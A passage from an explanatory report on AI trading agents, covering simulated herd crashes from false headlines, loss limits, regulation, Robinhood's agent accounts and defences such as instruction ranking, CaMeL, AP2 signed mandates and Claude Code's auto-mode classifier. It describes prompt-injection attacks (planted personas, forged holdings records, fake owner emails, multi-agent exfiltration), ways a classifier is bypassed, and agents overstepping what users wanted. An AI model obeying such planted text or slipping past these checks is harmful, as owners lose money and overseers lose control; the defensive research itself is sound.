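| Agents, no protection | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
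| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze provided most of the protection. It reacts to the price, so it works whether a lie, a real shock or a flaw in the model caused the move. The second-source rule protected only against the headline, and it works only if the second source is independent. When the rule failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

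### What the limits cost

The freeze works partly because it is so sensitive. With the simulation's settings, a fall of roughly 0.2% in a minute triggers it, and two agents selling everything at about the same time could cause that. It therefore also stops trading when nothing is wrong. In a calm hour, it halted the Gemini agents 2.4 times on average, which could freeze them for up to 24 minutes, and the DeepSeek agents 0.6 times. Real prices jump more often than the simulation's smooth random noise, so false halts could be more common in practice. An attacker might also trigger a freeze on purpose in a thinly traded share.

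A stop-loss can force an owner to sell at a bad price. When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% trading halt with a stop-loss at the same level, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds, and those agents' sales then pushed more agents past theirs. The freeze couldn't prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. Wang and Saxena conclude that a loss limit should stop the agent from trading without selling its shares.

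That advice suits a market full of similar agents better than a single cautious owner. One owner's sale of 300 shares hardly moves the price, and a stop-loss can cap the loss if buyers are available. A halt leaves the owner holding the shares. If the shares end the week down 20%, the owner has lost $6,000, even though the limit took effect at a $900 loss.

Wang and Saxena argue that halts don't trap investors, because owners also did better with the freeze and hard limits when the share's true value fell by 8%. But the value fell only once in that test, and an owner whose shares keep losing value for days might well want to sell.

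Losses can also stay below a limit. With hard limits alone, 6% of runs still ended in the headline crash, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. An agent that loses 2% every day never reaches a daily limit of 3%, but it loses a third of the account in 20 trading days. A limit on total losses would stop this agent, and it would have stopped the LLaMA model that went broke through small bets.

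Options can get around a limit that measures the wrong thing. An option is a contract to buy or sell shares at a set price. Suppose an agent collects $1 per share for promising to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and protects itself with a second contract that lets it sell them at $95. Its largest possible loss is

(100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

If someone persuades the agent to leave out the second contract, the agent could have to pay $100 each for worthless shares, making its largest possible loss (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900. Its view of the market hasn't changed, and a limit on the amount spent wouldn't account for the larger loss. The software has to calculate the largest loss on the whole position before it sends the order. It also needs the broker's own record of that position, because one agent described earlier relied on a false record of its holdings and sold shares it no longer had.

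### How well the simulation matches a real market

A market of four hundred identical agents trading one share is artificial, so Wang and Saxena changed the assumptions one at a time. The agents have no protection, and they follow DeepSeek's decisions except where noted in the table.

| Change to the simulation | Headline runs that crash, 200 agents | Headline runs that crash, 400 agents | Fall in the outside crash, 400 agents |
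|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every minute | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own interval, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
| Headline reaches half the agents | 0% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Mix of all three models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |
| Five investor personas | 4% | 100% | 14.1% |

Timing matters more than whether the agents are identical. A mix of models hardly helped against the headline, but giving the agents different decision intervals prevented most crashes with 400 agents. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Real agents don't share a schedule, so varied intervals are probably the most realistic setup. Faster models would make things worse, because the agents would sell sooner as the price fell.

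The number of agents needed also grows with the size of the market. The basic simulation resembles a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash every time. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the more than 150,000 agent accounts that the American broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those accounts would all have to hold the same share and act on one model's decisions at about the same time.

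The simulated agents also could not look for a second report or ask their owners, and Luna's replies to some hoaxes suggest it might have done so. But the value traders always knew the share was worth $100. Real buyers would not know at first whether the headline was true and might wait, which could make the fall deeper.

Professional traders seem unlikely to supply these agents soon. They told Risk.net that agentic traders are still far off (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). For now, the simulation is a better guide to what customers' own agents might do.

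All the simulated shocks also pushed the price down, so the experiment barely tests whether position limits stop oversized purchases. Such purchases are the more direct danger to a single owner. In Wang and Saxena's other study, for example, false good news led the agent to commit 160% of its own money.

### Requests from regulators

Regulators already require similar controls from firms that trade with conventional software. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after an error reactivated old code on one of its servers. While processing 212 customer orders, its system sent out more than 4 million orders. The SEC penalised the firm under Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. European rules require firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can cancel their unexecuted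 orders.

These rules don't fully protect an agent's owner. A limit on credit or capital can stop an order that the account cannot pay for, but it won't necessarily stop the agent from putting all of the owner's cash into one volatile share.

In 2026, regulators mostly asked questions and gave general advice about agents:

- In April, the Bank of England told British lawmakers that it was testing whether AI agents might trade as a herd, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).
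- In June, Democrats on a US House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about herding and correlated trades by customers' agents.
- FINRA, which oversees American brokers, named agents as a new risk area. It advised brokers to build in safeguards, track what agents do and decide where people need to oversee them, as The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports.
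- In November, Hong Kong's securities regulator was planning guidance that keeps people accountable for what agents do, according to Srinivasan (2026), in *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*.

The Bank of England came closest to proposing a specific control. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that agents which respond alike could amplify volatility. She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models cause a meltdown. Wang and Saxena describe the speech as a warning that agents could trigger a meltdown, which slightly overstates it. Breeden raised the idea as something for the Bank's simulations to explore, and said trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research.

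A market-wide switch would also miss an agent that ruins its owner without disturbing the market. Only the owner, the broker or whoever runs the agent can set a limit that fits the owner's risk tolerance.

### What Robinhood enforces

Robinhood opened its accounts to customers' own AI agents in May 2026, and other brokers have done the same. The agent trades from a separate account, so it can use only the money its owner puts there. Robinhood also notifies the owner after each trade and lets them disconnect the agent with one tap (Robinhood, 2026). The company says it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

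The separate account is the strongest of these protections, because no message to the agent can give it access to the owner's other money. The account caps total losses as long as the agent can't lose more than the account holds. But Robinhood now allows agents to trade options, and it warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

Within the account, the protections are weaker. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* explains that an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it not to ask. This suggests that confirmation for an outside agent depends on the agent's own behaviour, which an attacker may be able to change. Robinhood later added agents that run inside its app, and *Put institutional power to work* lists trade approvals for them that are on by default. Approvals would also spread sales out over time, much like the varied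 decision intervals in the simulation. However, an owner who has read the same false headline might approve the sale.

Robinhood's customer guides don't mention a loss limit, position limit or automatic halt for agent trading, although its credit card for agents has a spending limit that only the customer controls. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, but doesn't say that the agent has to use it before placing the order.

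An owner who wants a tighter limit can deposit less money or keep approvals on. Disconnecting the agent is a poor substitute, because the owner has to notice the problem first, and the simulated crash took only a few minutes. Disconnecting may also not stop orders already sent. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, warned that disabling the agent would not cancel any order Robinhood had already received.

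## Keeping the owner's risk limits out of others' reach

A limit in ordinary software protects an owner only if nobody else can loosen it or supply it with false figures. There are four main proposals for preventing this. Developers can train models to rank instructions by source, or keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that plans. The owner can sign the limits cryptographically. The agent can submit risky steps to a person or a separate model for approval.

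### Training a model to rank instructions

The rankings of authority in the first section help only if models follow them under attack. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how they trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini (2025) to do this:

1. They prepared high-ranking rules, such as never revealing a certain PIN, each with a small program that checks whether a reply obeys the rule.
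2. An attacking model wrote a lower-ranking message meant to break the rule, tried it on GPT-5-Mini and revised it a limited number of times.
3. GPT-5-Mini answered the final message several times, and the training rewarded replies that obeyed the rule.

Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure. Without those tasks, the model refused far too often.

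After training, the model followed the higher-ranking rule 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. In a harder test, 127 paid attackers refined their messages over repeated attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, or 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own replies for violations. They made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, so an outsider who can send only one email would do much worse. Training did little harm to the model's other abilities. Maths and science scores held steady, but the share of its chat answers that beat those of an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%.

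Other models vary widely. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations. On average, these followed the system prompt's rule over a user's conflicting request 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's task over instructions in tool results only 69.6% of the time. On the tool-result tests, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) scored 100%, Grok 4.20 (2026) 61% and Qwen3-235B (2025) 5%. Some failures are easy to fix. Grok scored 31% with no warning about tool results in its system prompt and 89% with a detailed one, though the same warning made no difference to Qwen's score.

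An owner's limit isn't safe even with Opus 4.6, which got a perfect score, because some of the attacks described earlier on OpenClaw's identity files still worked against the model.

### Planning without reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't depend on a model's judgement about whom to obey. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes the design. It has four parts:

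- **Planner:** a model that reads the owner's request but no outside material, and writes a short program for the task.
- **Reader:** a second model, with no tools, that reads material such as emails and returns the values the program needs.
- **Interpreter:** ordinary software that runs the program, calls the tools and labels every value with its source and who may read it.
- **Policies:** rules in code that use these labels to allow or deny each tool call.

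An instruction hidden in an email can change a value, such as the wording of a summary, but it can't add a payment to the plan.

This protection can make agents slow and unable to complete many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 and let four attacks through. In *ToolFence* (2026), an agent running on Qwen3-Max (2025) took 6.3 seconds per task without protection, 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 10.3 seconds with ToolFence. According to *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL makes models read about 2.8 times as much text and write about 2.7 times as much. *TraceGrant* (2026) reports that its own design takes only 1.32 times as long as an unprotected agent on DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026). All these comparisons come from researchers promoting alternatives,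 so they may show CaMeL at its worst.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because the planner can't see the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write branches in advance for what might appear there. Their version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

CaMeL also has a gap when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The lead agent's planner never saw the instruction, but the lead agent copied the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as its user's words, so it also emailed the data to an outsider. The researchers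 closed the gap by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately.

The table shows results for their extended version on a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks.

| Model (release year) | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, extended CaMeL | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, extended CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
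| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 24.6% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 36.1% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 24.7% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models cope better with the restrictions. This seems right, but the stronger models also had little to gain from them. With the restrictions, GPT-5.5 completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks, and it had already resisted every attack without them. On a second set of tasks, from industrial maintenance, it completed only 8 points fewer. The best argument for accepting such a loss is that the test used a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who adapts might find one that works on GPT-5.5.

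Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to write its whole program before it gets any results, so it can't add a step when something unexpected turns up. CaMeL ran without any policies in these tests, so they covered the separation of plans from data but not whether a policy would enforce a risk limit.

### A budget with the owner's signature

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for shopping, on the assumption that the agent itself might be an attacker. It relies on cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and which stop matching if anyone alters the document. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a purchase that the owner won't be present to approve:

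1. The agent drafts an open mandate, a document that states the owner's limits. AP2 gives a budget and a list of allowed payment methods as examples.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the mandate to the owner, who signs it. The mandate names the agent's own key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent chooses a purchase, the merchant signs its exact contents, and the agent signs a closed mandate for that purchase.
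4. The merchant and the payment provider each check the purchase against the owner's limits in ordinary code, then accept or reject it.

An outsider who takes over the agent after step 2 can't raise the budget, because the altered mandate would no longer match the owner's signature. The outsider might still try to spend the same budget several times. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one, but this rule relies on the agent, which the outsider now controls, so a payment provider would be wise to keep its own count of what has been spent.

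AP2 is weaker before the owner signs a mandate. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) notes that AP2 doesn't protect the catalogue data, tool results and messages that shape a mandate. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AP2, concludes that the protocol controls what an agent carries out but not how the agent decides. A false product description could lead to a bad purchase even if every signature is valid. Because the agent drafts the limits, a misled agent could also write $5,000 where the owner said $500, and the owner would have to notice before signing.

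An owner who signs limits in advance doesn't have to approve each purchase, but anything outside the limits has to wait for a new signature. The AP2 specification gives no figures for delay or failed purchases. The details may change, since work on the core specification is due to continue at FIDO, an industry standards group.

### Approval by a person or a second model

Coding agents commonly ask their users before running a command. Claude Code's auto mode instead sends the request to a classifier, a model that decides only whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how it works:

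1. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check.
2. The classifier judges everything else, such as commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools.
3. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about each blocked action and releases the harmless ones.
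4. The agent learns why the classifier blocked an action and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision, and hiding tool results from the classifier keeps it from reading instructions planted in them. A separate probe scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

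In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 mostly harmless actions that agents took for the company's staff, which caused little disruption because the agent could usually try another way. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

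Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports better results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, devised attacks, and the classifier missed 12% of them. It missed 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 (all 2026) in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without checks, so the test is weak evidence of the classifier's value. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) are better evidence of what a reviewer can add, because OpenAI's similar review mode cut successful attacks on that model from 19% to 6%.

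### One rule and four attacks

Suppose an owner has $10,000 with a broker and signs a rule that a trading agent can put at most 10% of the account in one stock, can't borrow, and must stop trading after a 5% loss in a day. The broker's software checks every order against the rule and accepts a new rule only if the owner signs it. AP2 covers purchases, but it lets developers define new kinds of limits, and this example applies the same idea of signed limits to trading.

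The table compares four attempts by an attacker to make the agent buy far too much of one company's stock. Its entries are inferences from how each defence works, since nobody appears to have tested this case.

| Attack | Instruction ranking | CaMeL | Signed rule at the broker | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False post about the company | No protection | No protection if the plan depends on news | Caps the purchase at $1,000 | Unlikely to stop it |
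| Planted persona | Usually stops it on a web page, but not in the agent's own files | Stops it on a web page, but not in files the planner trusts | Blocks oversized orders | Probably blocks oversized orders |
| Forged holdings record | No protection | Stops it only if a policy demands the broker's figures | Stops it only if the software reads the broker's own books | Unlikely to stop it |
| Message claiming the owner's authority | Usually stops it in an email | Stops it in an email | Stops it | Probably stops it in an email |

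The false post says that a rival is about to buy the company at twice the current price. It contains no instruction, so a model that ranks instructions has nothing to reject. CaMeL's planner never reads the post, but its program may include a step that buys if the news is good, and the model that reads the post will report that it is. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because false information makes the agent follow a branch that the plan already contains. They demonstrated it with fake cookie notices inside adverts, which led an agent to the attacker's website. A classifier like auto mode's would not see the post, and a person asked to approve the purchase might believe it.

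The signed rule limits the loss from a bad trade but doesn't prevent the trade. If the agent puts $1,000 into the stock, the owner can lose at most $1,000 on it. But false posts about ten companies could lead the agent to put the whole account into overpriced shares without breaking the 10% cap. If all ten then fell by 20% overnight, the owner would lose $2,000 before the halt took effect.

The planted persona describes the agent as a fearless trader who backs one winner. Suppose it has reached a file that the agent loads as its own instructions, where ranking and CaMeL offer little protection. The agent then tries to buy $6,000 of the stock, and the broker's software blocks the order. But the cap limits only concentration, not volatility, so the persona can still make the agent bolder within it, for example by getting it to move from cash into the ten most volatile stocks it can find.

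The forged record is more dangerous because it can make the rule allow orders it should block. Suppose the account already holds $1,000 of the stock, but the record always shows none. Every further order for $1,000 then looks permissible, and after four of them half the account is in one stock. The owner's signature on the rule doesn't help, because only the holdings figures are false. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode's classifier can't tell where an agent got a value, since it doesn't see tool results. CaMeL's labels do record a value's source, so a policy could refuse any holdings figure that didn't come from the broker. But if the attacker has altered the tool that reports holdings, as Yan and colleagues did, the label may still look correct. Software that reads the broker's own books would refuse the first of the four orders. It should also calculate the day's loss from those books.

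The last attack is an email saying that the owner has raised the cap to 50% for the day. A well-trained model will usually ignore it, CaMeL's planner will never receive it, and auto mode's classifier would compare the oversized order with what the owner wrote. These defences weaken if the attacker can write in the owner's chat, because the message then looks like the owner's own. The broker's software would still refuse the order, even if the attacker controlled the agent completely, because raising the cap requires the owner's signature. The attacker's best remaining option is to have the agent ask the owner to sign a higher cap, and hope the owner signs without reading the request.

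### Careless approval and vague limits

People often approve requests without reading them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in promoting auto mode, and the testers had less at stake than an owner because they weren't working on their own projects. But low stakes alone don't explain why their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

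Evidence from real work is consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The best reply is to ask people for approval less often and about larger matters. The same users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. An owner who signs a trading rule doesn't need to approve orders within it, and a request to loosen the rule would be rare enough to stand out. The broker's software, not the agent, should write that request, and it should show the old and new limits side by side and the largest loss the new limit allows.

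It is also true that owners rarely state their tolerance for risk precisely. Even the rule in the example leaves several questions open:

- If a stock rises until it makes up 12% of the account, must the agent sell some?
- Does "no borrowing" cover borrowed shares as well as borrowed cash? If not, the agent can sell short.
- Does the daily loss run from the opening balance or the day's peak? An account that opens at $10,000, climbs to $10,600 and falls back has lost nothing by the first measure and 5.7% by the second.

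With a signed limit, somebody has to answer such questions early, because software can't check the rule until they do. AP2 requires anyone who defines a new kind of limit to say exactly how to evaluate it. A broker could offer standard definitions, so the owner only has to choose the percentages. The percentages would still only roughly reflect what the owner wants, but a rough cap is enough to rule out the worst losses.

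A classifier is less reliable when instructions are vague, because it has to infer what the owner meant. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions. Many got through because the agent made the change by editing a file, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The test shows how much the classifier depends on clear instructions, though the 81% rate doesn't describe ordinary use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

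### Emergencies and stolen accounts

A fixed rule can do harm in a real emergency. Suppose the account has lost 5% and the halt is in force when a company whose shares it holds admits to fraud. The agent can't sell the shares, but the owner still can, because the halt applies only to the agent. The owner could also sign an exception that allows the agent one order, up to a set amount, within the next hour.

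Tightening a limit can require less approval than loosening it. The broker could let the agent, or anyone the owner names, stop trading at once without a signature. An outsider might abuse this to freeze the account, but a few missed trades usually cost less than an unlimited loss. Loosening a limit is harder when the owner can't be reached to sign an exception. On a trading account, the agent should probably keep to the limit. On a hospital's computers, waiting might do more damage than acting, so the hospital would need a second person with the authority to sign.

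None of this helps much if a thief has the owner's account and signing key. The thief then looks like the owner to the software, much as the intruder at AIXBT's dashboard did. But an owner can make the theft harder and slower to exploit by keeping the signing key on a separate device, so that a stolen password isn't enough. The broker can also wait a day before a looser limit takes effect, much as Railway now delays deletions, and notify the owner through another channel. The real owner has to accept the same wait, and a thief who also controls the notifications can still wait out the delay.
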